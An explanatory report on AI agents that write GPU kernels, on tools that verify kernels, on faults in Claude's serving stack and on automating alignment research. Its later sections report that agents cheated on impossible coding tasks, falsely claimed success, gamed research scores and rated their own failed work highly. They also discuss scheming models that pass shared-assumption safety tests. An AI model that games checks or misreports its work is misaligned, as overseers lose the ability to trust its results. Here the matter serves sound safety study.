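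The researchers had to remove many kernels before they could measure even these gains. Each of the five agents had produced two sets of kernels for the 11 models, which made 110 combinations. Only 22 (20%) ran correctly without changes. In 72 the model crashed, and in 15 it ran but its output was badly wrong.

Wrong output is more dangerous than a crash, which the company will notice before release. Some sets of kernels passed every separate test but made the image generator produce only textures. People would spot that at once, but they might not notice a kernel that slightly distorted a language model's answers.

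Kernel speed in separate tests was also a poor guide to which agent a company should use. In those tests, Claude Code's kernels were as fast as KDA's or faster. But after faulty kernels were removed, KDA's worked in all 11 full models and Claude Code's in only six. KDA uses the same Claude model but adds a planning stage and has GPT-5.6 Sol review the work. The review may well explain the difference, though KDA also ran about 50% longer and had extra reference material.

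### Why kernels that pass separately fail together

A model's layers are built from smaller operations, and an agent can write kernels for both. The agents produced 71 winning kernels for whole layers, each of which gave correct results when the smaller operations inside it used production kernels. When the researchers replaced those production kernels with the agent's own, 26 of the 71 layers (37%) failed the correctness test, including 13 of Codex's 18.

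Part of the explanation may be that small errors accumulate. In these tests, a kernel could pass with up to 1% of its numbers too far from the reference. The next operation is often a multiplication that uses thousands of these numbers to compute each result. If each result uses 4,096 numbers and 1% of them are wrong, it depends on about 41 wrong numbers. These errors may be tiny or cancel out, but they no longer affect just 1% of the output.

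Kernels can also rely on details that no specification mentions. Suppose a production kernel always stores its results row by row, and an agent writes a layer that depends on that order. The agent then replaces the kernel with a faster one that stores the same numbers column by column. The layer and the new kernel each pass their own tests because their calculations are correct, but they may fail together because the layer reads the numbers in the wrong order.

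Kernels also have to work with the software around them. Production systems often compile a whole model at once, and some of the agents' kernels contained code that the compiler couldn't analyse. Others worked only for certain table sizes. These sizes change constantly on a busy server, because users send questions of different lengths and the system groups them into batches. The separate tests used at most five cases per operation. Among the removed kernels for which the researchers identified a cause, 86% had compiler conflicts or crashed on real requests.

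Random test data can differ from real data in ways that also affect speed. Some language models send each word to a few of many specialised parts, called experts. In one such model with 128 experts, random words and real conversations shared only four of their 16 busiest experts. A kernel tuned on random words may therefore be fast for a workload that users never produce.

Writing the kernels in order solves part of the problem. In a second round, the agents first fixed their small kernels and then rewrote the larger ones to work with them. This produced 80 correct layer kernels that were at least as fast as the production versions, compared with 45 when the agents combined kernels they had written separately. The second round took nearly 2,300 more agent-hours. In the full models, AKO's average speedup rose from 1.15 to 1.25 and Codex's from 0.96 to 1.10, while KDA's overall score fell slightly.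 The number of kernel sets that ran without changes rose only from 10 to 12 of 55, because the agents had not made their kernels fit the surrounding software.

### How the production successes fit in

Meta's reported successes don't contradict these results, because the studies compared different things:

| Work | What the kernels had to beat | Effort per operation | What the main figure measures |
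|---|---|---|---|
| *KernelEvolve* | PyTorch | Up to hundreds of revisions | Single kernels, 1.25 to 17 times as fast |
| Zhang and colleagues | PyTorch with fast multiplication on | Five answers without feedback | All correct kernels, 0.88 times as fast |
| Oliaro and colleagues | Kernels in production software | Typically 2 to 12 hours for the coding agents | Whole models, at most 1.25 times as fast |

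The choice of task probably matters most. Experts have spent years tuning the main operations of popular language models, so an agent has little left to improve there, but hardly anyone has tuned a data-preparation step for Meta's own chip. A 17-fold gain on such a step may be due as much to a slow old version as to the agent's skill, though Meta still gets the faster kernel. If a kernel lets Meta prepare data on the same chip as the model, it can also avoid a network delay, a saving that the kernel's measured speedup doesn't include.

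Effort also matters, but more effort against a narrow test mainly produces kernels that do well on that test. GPT-5.5 had to answer the KernelBench problems without compiling or timing anything, a restriction no company would impose on an agent. In a 2026 contest, teams had 13 weeks to optimise five kernels for language models, and KDA did well in all three categories for fully automated agents. Oliaro and colleagues cite AKO's developers, who claim their agent beat expert kernels on nine of ten kinds of operation. However, agents also had plenty of time in the whole-model study, and most of their kernel sets still failed when installed.

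A company can test kernels in its own software and install only the ones that work, whereas the research teams' counts include the failures. The company's successes may therefore be real even if most of its agents' attempts fail. To judge how useful the agents are, outsiders would need to know how many attempts the company discarded, what the checks cost and how much faster the whole product became. Tests inside the serving software, and mathematical proofs for some kernels, can make the selection more reliable.

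The speedup from an agent's kernels can also shrink as people improve the production software. KDA's first set of kernels took more than 1,700 agent-hours and made the 11 models about 13% faster on average. Oliaro and colleagues timed 13 models on two versions of vLLM, a popular serving program, released about four months apart. On the same type of GPU, the median model was 7% faster at handling many requests and 9% faster at answering each one with the newer version. A company that installs an agent's kernels should compare them with the default again after each major update, because a kernel that once saved money may be slower than the new default.

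## Checking kernels and serving systems before release

A company that replaces a kernel or retunes its serving stack usually wants the same answers as before at a lower cost. But two correct kernels often give slightly different numbers, so the company first has to decide what counts as the same answer.

Suppose a chip keeps only three digits of each number and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds that to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The exact answer is 100.8, and neither order is a mistake.

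Real chips have the same problem, though they keep more digits. A 32-bit number keeps about seven, and some 16-bit formats keep only two or three. A GPU kernel splits a long sum among thousands of threads, or strands of work that run at the same time, and many ways of speeding up a kernel also change the order of the additions.

Tests therefore need a tolerance, the largest difference from the reference that still counts as a pass. A very small tolerance rejects good kernels, and a large one lets wrong kernels through.

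### Errors that a tolerance hides

Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, describe a faulty kernel that an AI agent wrote for a KernelBench problem. It had to add up a column of numbers and apply GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns strongly negative ones into almost zero. A loop stopped one step early, so the kernel added only half the column. KernelBench's random inputs made even half the column add up to a strongly negative number, so the right and wrong totals both came out close to zero. Two invented columns show the effect:

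| Sum of half the column | Sum of the whole column | Faulty output | Correct output | Passes with a tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −8 | −0.0001 | 0.0000 | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | 4.0 | 8.0 | No |

In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the largest difference was 0.0005, so running the same test for longer would hardly have helped. Testing with positive inputs would have exposed the fault immediately.

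Biberstein and colleagues built a program called Dirigo to find such faults. They ran it on 6,988 agent-written kernels that had passed KernelBench's tests. It found 600 wrong kernels (8.6%) and showed that 1,646 were correct at every output. It reached no complete verdict on the rest, about two thirds, so the real error rate could be higher. But some of the 600 may be wrong only on inputs that a real model never produces.

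Sometimes no tolerance works. In *RACER*, Vu and Tan (2026) found a sign error in a kernel from FlagGems, a public kernel library. The kernel had to recover a variance from a stored value that included a tiny constant, ε, which prevents division by zero. It should have subtracted ε but added it again, so its result was too large by 2ε. If ε is 0.00001, a variance of 1 comes out as 1.00002, which is closer to the right answer than many correct kernels get. A variance of 0.00001 comes out as 0.00003, three times the correct value, yet a tolerance of 0.01 still accepts it. Vu and Tan warn that errors like this could build up over millions of training steps.

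### Tests on varied inputs and in real software

A company can test a kernel by itself, test it inside the serving software, or try to prove that it computes the same thing as the reference. These checks give different guarantees:

| Check | What a pass shows | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on varied inputs | The outputs were close to the reference's in those runs | The reference is right and the tolerance is sensible | Untested inputs and faults that depend on rare timing |
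| Tests in the serving software | The whole model kept its benchmark scores and speed | The benchmarks resemble what users ask for | Small drops and rare requests |
| Equivalence proof | Both kernels compute the same formula for every input | Numbers need no rounding, and the prover models the chip correctly | Rounding errors, speed and the surrounding software |

Tests on varied inputs are cheap and work for any kernel. Reversing the signs of the inputs was enough to expose the false ReLU kernel in the KernelBench study. But Vu and Tan found several kinds of fault that random inputs rarely reveal:

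- One kernel should have replaced numbers exactly equal to a threshold with zero but left them unchanged. A random number almost never equals the threshold exactly.
- Another added its result to a memory cell without clearing the cell first. Such cells often contain zero during tests and something else in production.
- A third wrote past the end of its table for certain lengths. Tests usually compare only the table, so they don't notice damage to the memory beside it.

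A careful tester who knows what to look for can catch many of these by including threshold values, filling the memory with junk before each run and inspecting the area around the output.

Tests inside the serving software can reveal problems that nobody thought of. In *RealisticTritonBench*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 31 tasks from developers' changes to PyTorch and the serving programs vLLM and SGLang, all of which are widely used. For each task, a language model gets a description and some of the surrounding code, then writes a kernel in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming. The researchers replace the original kernel with the new one. They test the new kernel alone, then measure the whole model's accuracy and the time the whole system takes.

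The language models completed 18.7% of the tasks on average, and their kernels preserved the larger model's accuracy in about 48% of cases. The typical speedup was close to zero. The models included GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, so newer ones may well do better.

These tests are hard to game, because a kernel that only tricks a timer doesn't make the whole system faster. But a test with only a few hundred questions can still miss a small drop in accuracy.

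### How Volta proves two kernels equivalent

An equivalence proof covers all inputs by treating them as unknowns, as in school algebra. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, describe a program called Volta that does this for GPU kernels. One of their examples is softmax, an operation that turns a list of scores into probabilities. With two scores, *a* and *b*, a simple kernel computes the first probability as

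e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

Exponentials quickly become too large for a computer to store, so a better kernel first subtracts the higher score, *M*, from both:

e^(*a* − *M*) / (e^(*a* − *M*) + e^(*b* − *M*))

Volta compares the two kernels as follows:

1. It reads their low-level code and gives each input a symbol, such as *a*, instead of a number.
2. It runs the threads one after another. Each thread runs until it reaches a barrier, a point where threads must wait for one another.
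3. It records which threads read and write each memory cell. If two threads use the same cell, at least one of them writes to it and no barrier separates them, Volta reports a data race. The result could then depend on which thread happens to be faster.
4. It works out a formula for every output and rearranges the formulas into a standard form. Multiplying the top and bottom of the second softmax formula by e^*M* gives the first, so the two kernels match.

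Volta needs to try only one order of running the threads, because Driscoll and colleagues proved that if this order has no race or deadlock (threads waiting for one another forever), every other order leads to the same formulas. Comparing the formulas took less than three minutes for each kernel they evaluated. Volta also found races in three kernels from a widely cited NVIDIA tutorial. These kernels relied on a behaviour that NVIDIA later stopped guaranteeing.

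The guarantee applies to what Driscoll and colleagues call "a well-defined class" of kernels, those whose thread count, table sizes, memory addresses and branch outcomes are all known before they receive their data. Matrix multiplication and attention usually qualify. Sorting doesn't, because each step depends on which number is larger. Top-k, which finds the *k* highest values in a list, is excluded for the same reason. Many language models use it to choose experts.

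Volta also compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way. It treats numbers as exact, which lets it match kernels that add in different orders but prevents it from detecting rounding errors. It would accept the faulty variance kernel from the KernelBench study, which used a correct formula but gave a wrong result because of rounding. A company therefore still needs to run a kernel on actual floating-point numbers after proving it correct.

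### Proofs that agents write but do not judge

Many of the fastest kernels use features that provers can't handle. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with a three-step method that proves facts about simpler versions of the kernels.

First, a program runs the new kernel several times on the same inputs, with artificial delays in some threads. It compares the contents of memory across runs bit for bit. Any difference means the result depends on timing. If the kernel passes and matches the reference exactly in every test, the process stops there.

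Otherwise, agents rewrite both the kernel and the reference as simpler programs that use as few simultaneous threads as possible. Each rewrite's output must match its original's bit for bit on every test. The rewrite does the arithmetic in the same order as the original, so rounding can't explain a difference.

In the last step, agents translate the simple programs into Kuiper, a language designed for proofs. They write a specification from the trusted reference alone, so a mistake in the new kernel can't influence it. They then prove that both programs meet the specification, and proof-checking software verifies every step.

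The agents do most of the work, but they never decide whether it is correct, which matters because an agent that misunderstands a kernel may also misjudge its own proof. Establishing correctness takes either an exact match or a valid proof. The specification is the weak point. Two quite different kernels could both meet a specification that required only that a program not crash, so the researchers read all the specifications themselves.

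The researchers tried the method on 100 kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol had written, all of which had passed KernelBench's tests. Two were empty and did no calculation. They may have passed because the output memory still contained the reference's answer from an earlier run. Another 15 matched the reference exactly. The researchers took 14 of the rest through the whole process and proved 11 correct. One of the other three replaced an exponential with an approximation, which may be good enough in practice but can't be proved equivalent because the formula is different.

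The full process took a median of nearly two and a half hours per kernel, compared with about a minute and a half for the timing test alone. A company could wait that long to check a kernel that will run for months, but probably not to check each of the hundreds of drafts an agent tries.

To evaluate the timing test, the researchers had an agent plant timing faults in the kernels. The test detected 92 of 143. Of the 51 it missed, 31 never affected the output. The other 20 involved threads within a single warp, a group of 32 threads that run together, so the added delays can't separate them. The test also found four unreported problems, two of them clear bugs, in public kernels that each combine much of a model's work. Agents repaired all four. Three repairs changed the speed by less than 2%, and the fourth made the kernel about 10% slower.

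The proof applies to the simple programs, and only tests connect those programs to the kernels that the company will run. The tests could miss a fault that appears only on one very unusual input.

### Bugs in widely used kernels

Provers have also found faults in kernels that people already rely on. Vu and Tan's program, Racer, checked 2,408 kernels from 41 public projects and found 82 bugs, of which 76 were new. Developers had confirmed 41 when the paper appeared. The researchers estimate that an idealised version of ordinary testing could have found only 47 of the 82. Volta found 9. Part of the difference is probably that Racer, unlike Volta, can analyse all the blocks of threads together and follow a calculation through several kernels.

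For each pair of kernels, Racer reports that they are equivalent, gives an input on which they differ, or returns "Unknown". A company needs a rule for the unknown cases, because someone in a hurry will be tempted to count them as passes on the grounds that the prover found no difference.

*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) examined kernels in which some threads fetch data while others calculate, so one missing wait can ruin the result. Some of the kernels came from experts, others from compilers or AI agents. The paper's program verified 105 of 189 configurations, typically in about 15 seconds each, flagged 64 for possible errors, and reached neither result for the other 20. Its reports led to fixes in several major projects, including vLLM. The program can also show which waits are unnecessary, and removing those cut running time by up to 15%.

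So a proof is now practical for many important kernels, though far from all. The bugs in established libraries also mean that a trusted reference may be wrong, in which case a proof of equivalence shows only that the new kernel has the same fault.

### Agents that tune the serving stack

Even with correct kernels, a serving stack needs the right settings. It controls the batch size, the number precision and a cache that stores intermediate results to avoid recalculating them. For a language model, it also handles sampling, which is picking each next token (a word or part of a word) from the model's probabilities. Agents can adjust all of these to save money.

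*FlashVector* (Wu, Lemire and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that speeds up model serving at Unity, whose advertising platform uses hundreds of models to choose ads for mobile games. The agents pick one layer of the stack, measure where the time goes, make a change and test it. They found that a data conversion was slowing down one model and rewrote it to run up to 30 times as fast. For another, they cut the number of copies of the model on each processor from 12 to 3 and stopped grouping requests. Across the production models that Unity reports, servers handled between 1.1 and 2 times as many requests as before.

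FlashVector's most useful idea for quality assurance is that different changes should meet different standards:

| Change | Requirement |
|---|---|
| New code, same arithmetic in the same order | Predictions exactly equal to the old ones |
| New code, different order of arithmetic | At least 99.9% of predictions within 0.001 of the old ones |
| Deliberate approximation | Acceptable effect on business results |
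| New settings only | Good speed on copies of live requests |

A fused attention kernel met the strictest standard, exact equality, and still ran 3.6 times as fast as the old code, so that standard doesn't rule out large speedups.

A change must also produce a real speedup. Repeated measurements of the unchanged system varied by up to 6% either way, so FlashVector takes more measurements before it accepts a gain smaller than that. It then tests the whole stack under realistic load, and its agents submit settings changes for review.

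These standards would need some changes for a language model. An ad model's prediction is a number, so old and new predictions are easy to compare. A language model generates one token at a time, and a tiny difference that changes one token can change the rest of the answer, so it makes more sense to compare the probabilities before sampling.

The rule for new settings is also too lenient. FlashVector assumes they don't affect predictions, so it mainly checks speed. In a language model, a different batch size can change the order of additions or trigger a bug that other sizes don't.

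### Three faults in Claude's serving stack

Anthropic had this problem in 2025, when three faults in its serving stack made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. People were responsible for the faults, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes to the company's own changes without mentioning agents.

Starting on 5 August, the first fault sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

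A status notice quoted by Willison (2025) described the problem as affecting "a small percentage" of requests. That was fair as an average, but about 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so a few people got many bad answers in a row.

On 25 August, a wrong setting caused another fault on Anthropic's servers that use TPUs, which are AI chips designed by Google. An optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain a Thai word, and code could contain obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

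Claude samples only from the more likely tokens. The remaining fault involved the approximate version of top-k that the TPU servers used to find these tokens quickly. This method may make mistakes about very unlikely tokens but shouldn't miss the likely ones. The fault's history began in December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared when Claude was set to choose it every time. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers, while the compiler had converted others to 32-bit. For example, probabilities of 0.3341 and 0.3338 both round to 0.334 in a step that keeps only three digits, so two steps could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround.

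In August 2025 engineers found the cause of the disagreement, fixed it and removed the workaround. No one knew that the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the approximate top-k operation, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same request could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

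Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. User complaints then suggested that Claude Opus 3 was also affected, and Anthropic added it to its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September. The company never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well.

### Why the evaluations missed the faults

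Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model, and released changes to a small group first. None of this revealed the problem, and the company started investigating because users kept complaining.

One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a bad token in the middle of an answer may not change the final result. A benchmark that checks only the result will then count the answer as correct, even though a user sees a Thai word in an English paragraph. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower a score by at most 0.8 points, even if it ruins every affected answer, and a careful comparison on 1,000 questions would usually miss such a small drop.

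The faults also produced different symptoms on different types of server, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules protected users but made the bugs harder to trace, because they limited which conversations engineers could read.

Afterwards Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters, switched to exact top-k and used 32-bit numbers for more of the calculation, which slightly reduced efficiency. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish a working version from a broken one, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the live system, since a test on separate servers can't detect that live requests are going to the wrong place.

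The proof tools described above couldn't have helped much, because they analyse code for NVIDIA chips. An exact comparison might have helped. Anthropic's engineers eventually wrote a small program that reproduced the top-k bug on a TPU and gave correct results on an ordinary processor. The difficulty was knowing which operation and batch size to try.

An agent could easily repeat the engineers' mistake. Good programmers remove an old workaround after fixing its apparent cause, and an agent that tidies up code may do this many times a day. But agents could also do checks that people rarely have time for, such as running every operation with hundreds of batch sizes on each type of chip after every change.

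### Whether numerical changes can affect safety

A cheaper setting can make a model less safe without changing its average quality, because safety and quality depend on different requests. If a company checks only quality, for example with a mathematics test, it won't detect that the model has become slightly more willing to help with dangerous requests.

Ordinary rounding differences should have little effect on the overall refusal rate. Suppose a model's answer to a dangerous request could begin with "Sorry" or "Sure", with probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%. If the serving stack always picks the more likely token, a tiny rounding difference can turn a refusal into a helpful answer. But few requests are this evenly balanced, and rounding should push about as many towards refusal as away from it. The main risk is that an attacker will search for the evenly balanced requests.

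A change is more worrying if its errors push the model's outputs in one direction. Storing all of a model's weights with fewer digits alters every calculation, and the errors may not cancel out. If safety training changed the weights only slightly, rounding them could erase some of those changes while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact.

Faults like Anthropic's top-k bug could do more harm by weakening refusals. If a model has a 99% chance of starting its reply with "Sorry" and the serving stack drops the most likely token, the model must start with a token from the remaining 1%. It might still refuse a sentence later, since Claude often recovers from such mistakes. Anthropic reported worse quality and no effect on refusals, so this is a prediction from how sampling works.

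Differences between training and serving software could also matter. In reinforcement learning, serving software often generates the model's answers, and separate training software recalculates the probability of each token before it adjusts the weights. If the two use different kernels or precision, their probabilities will differ slightly. If the training software calculated every token's probability 0.1% too high, the probability of a 1,000-token answer would be too high by a factor of 1.001^1,000, or about 2.7. Real errors mostly cancel out, but any that remain distort what the model learns, including in safety post-training. If testers evaluate the model with the training software, they also aren't testing quite the same system that users get.

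A company can measure the effect of a new setting fairly cheaply by sending the same 2,000 dangerous requests to the old and new versions of the serving stack, with the same weights, and counting the answers that changed. If 30 refusals became helpful answers and 28 helpful answers became refusals, the difference is probably noise. If the numbers were 50 and 8, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the company would know that the cheaper setting had made the model less safe. The company has to run the test on every type of chip that serves users, because two of Anthropic's three faults occurred only on TPUs. If agents retune the stack after each new release, as FlashVector's do, the company also has to repeat the test each time they change something.

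## Research results and safety evaluations produced by agents

A company may switch every user to a new serving setting based on a count of how many refusals the setting changed. If an agent did the counting, the count is an artifact just as a kernel is, and a mistake in it can let an unsafe model reach users.

Agents already produce some of the evidence on how safe new models are. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that automated auditing is the best overall measure of whether a model behaves as people intend, though he calls it very imperfect. These audits have the same design as the Petri audits in the AAR study. If the auditing agent never tries the situation in which the model misbehaves, the company gets a clean report.

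A wrong research conclusion does harm more slowly. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives the example of a 2006 paper that helped cement a theory about which protein causes Alzheimer's disease. The paper contained clear evidence of fraud, but the theory guided the field for nearly 20 years, possibly in the wrong direction. The theory had other support too, so it's hard to say how much the paper contributed. AI research moves faster than biology, so if an agent wrongly reports that a training method makes models honest, several other projects may depend on that claim within a month.

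Findings are also harder to check than kernels. A tester can compare a new kernel with a trusted reference, but nobody has a trusted answer to an open research question.

### The argument that reviewers will miss the errors

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at AISI examine a popular plan for making very advanced AI safe. Under this plan, each generation of agents helps people work out how to make the next one safe. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps assess its own successor.

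Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing this research are not scheming themselves. (Whether agents would undermine research on purpose is a separate question.) They argue that the plan could still produce a convincing assessment of a dangerous model. The argument has four premises:

1. A safety assessment depends on tasks that people judge badly. Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm just to see what happens, so researchers use proxies such as honesty tests. Someone then has to decide how much a good score on the proxy means, and experts can be wrong about this in a consistent direction.
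2. Agents learn from human approval. Where approval is a poor guide to correctness, training removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
3. Agents' errors are harder to spot than human errors. Agents make unfamiliar kinds of mistake, produce more work than people can read carefully, may share the same blind spots, and may one day use arguments that people can't follow.
4. Trial and error can't correct the mistakes in time. Physicists gave up the aether, a substance once thought to carry light waves, after experiments and a better theory counted against it. A company might discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after deploying the model.

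One of their examples of an unfamiliar mistake is an agent naming a file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the name, it can detect that it is being tested and may behave better than usual. A human researcher would be unlikely to reveal the test this way, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Even Leike, who is much more optimistic, admits that Anthropic worked on hard tasks of this kind for much of 2025 and made little progress.

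The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of attempts. These tests show that agents claim success they haven't earned, but not that reviewers miss it, since the testers evidently caught these cases. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

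The third premise compares agents with people, but the paper has no experiment that measures how often reviewers miss each kind of error. It proposes such an experiment, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of research papers and another team tries to find them.

How far the fourth premise holds depends on how dangerous the model is. OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, noticed the problem within days and withdrew it. This trial and error worked tolerably well, but it wouldn't work for a model that could do irreversible damage in its first week.

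### Ten tests that share an assumption

Errors that many findings share deserve closer examination because they can make a large body of evidence nearly worthless, even when each piece is sound.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that its new model is scheming, and it runs ten tests. A model that isn't scheming always passes. A scheming model has a 30% chance of passing any one test. If the tests fail independently of one another, it passes all ten with a probability of 0.3^10, or about 0.000006. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model with ten passes is scheming is

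(0.2 × 0.000006) / (0.2 × 0.000006 + 0.8 × 1)

which is roughly 1 in 700,000.

Now suppose that all ten tests work only if the model can't tell a test from real use, and that there is a 10% chance it can. If it can, a scheming model passes every test. Each test can still have the same 30% miss rate overall, so anyone who examined the tests one at a time would find them as good as before. But a scheming model would pass all ten about 10% of the time.

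| Tests the model has passed | Chance that it is scheming |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5 |
| Ten independent tests | About 1 in 700,000 |
| Ten tests that share the assumption | About 1 in 40 |
| A hundred tests that share the assumption | About 1 in 40 |
| Ten that share the assumption and one that doesn't | About 1 in 130 |

Adding one test of a different sort, with the same miss rate, removes more than two thirds of the remaining risk, while adding ninety more of the same sort removes none of it. Agents can produce those ninety with very little effort, so a company could easily mistake a long report for strong evidence. The company also can't simply correct for shared assumptions, because nobody has a complete list of them.

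Some evidence suggests that agents share errors. In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026), agents that reviewed their own work mostly gave it high marks even when it had failed. The paper attributes this to the worker and the reviewer using the same pre-trained model. Wen and colleagues found that agents working in parallel soon settled on a few similar methods unless each one got a different starting direction.

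Human researchers also share errors, as physicists once did about the aether, so the difference between them and agents is one of degree. Using agents from several companies should help with faults that come from one company's training, but it would help less with faults that come from the human writing all the agents were trained on.

### The case for automating the research

Leike replies, in effect, that a company only has to build an AI system that is as good as people at alignment research and that people have good reason to trust, rather than solve the hardest version of the problem. Researchers could still read and understand that system's work, since it would be in their own field. The system could then work on models smarter than people.

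He also thinks much of the research is measurable. Researchers can score weak-to-strong training (described below), score a model's behaviour with automated audits, and test their safeguards by having AI systems attack them. For skills that are hard to measure, such as choosing which ideas are worth pursuing, he suggests letting agents try many things and asking them to replicate the most interesting results several times. Replication would catch a lucky result but not an assumption the agents share, because each replication would probably make the same one.

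A reader commenting on Leike's essay argues that a person can't take over judgement as a separate step, because an agent that writes an experiment makes dozens of small choices about what to record, what to plot and which odd results to mention, and nobody has time to check them all.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. For some work, they only need to check whether a number went up. For what he calls normal science, they must judge whether an experiment is informative and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and they have a good record of doing so. For conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little except think about the problem, and their record is much weaker.

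Carlsmith is optimistic about automating the first two kinds, and he wants to use the results to make the third safer. Agents could run thousands of experiments on how to detect scheming, or on whether a model that does well on tasks people can check also does well on tasks they can't. He expects this to require a lot of time and money and thinks failure is quite possible.

In the comments on a LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith grants that research on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than research on making it safe. A critic there objects that ordinary science also relies heavily on conceptual thinking. If so, ordinary science, Carlsmith's middle category, is harder to automate than it looks.

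Bowkis and colleagues agree with Leike and Carlsmith that people should not rely on agents' judgement where they can't evaluate it. The two groups disagree about how much of a safety assessment can avoid such judgement. Bowkis and colleagues think the most important parts can't, because someone always has to decide what the experiments imply about a new and more capable model. Leike and Carlsmith think measurable work can achieve a lot first, and might provide better tools for the parts that depend on judgement.

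### A research problem with a clear score

The best result for automation so far comes from Wen and colleagues, whose agents studied weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, with some errors, and researchers look for ways to make the stronger model outperform the weak one. This setup is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are.

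The measure is called performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, then the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, so its score is 0.75. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

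Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked with a teacher model of half a billion parameters and a student model of 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. The agents chose their own methods, ran their own experiments and shared what they found. They never had the correct test labels, and sent their predictions to a separate program that returned only a score.

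Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, the agents had far more hours and could invent new methods, while the researchers were adjusting existing ones. The study shows that agents can search very effectively for less than the price of a small research team, but it does not show that an agent is a better researcher than a human per hour of work.

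The agents could submit as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 must be luck, but probably not most of it, because the best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics problems (Anthropic, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). On programming problems it recovered 0.47, about twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

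The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method. Wen and colleagues call it one of the top-performing ideas and list its score as 0.78, so they may not have tried the 0.97 method in production. They suspect they applied the tested method too simply. Still, they conclude that agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

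The agents also tried to game the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some kept the luckiest of many training runs, and some worked out hidden answers from changes in the score. On the mathematics data, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was as strict as around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

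The researchers found these cases and disqualified them, but a held-out test can miss such shortcuts if its questions come from a source similar to the original data. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data also did well on the harder test questions meant to catch them, because those questions had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

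### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that a program could not grade. They gave agents the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

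One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm for when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional GPU credit and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. This was better than expected, since nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had predicted the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

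The authors rejected both papers without hesitation, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1. They found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent tried six approaches, abandoned them all within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time writing up a negative result.

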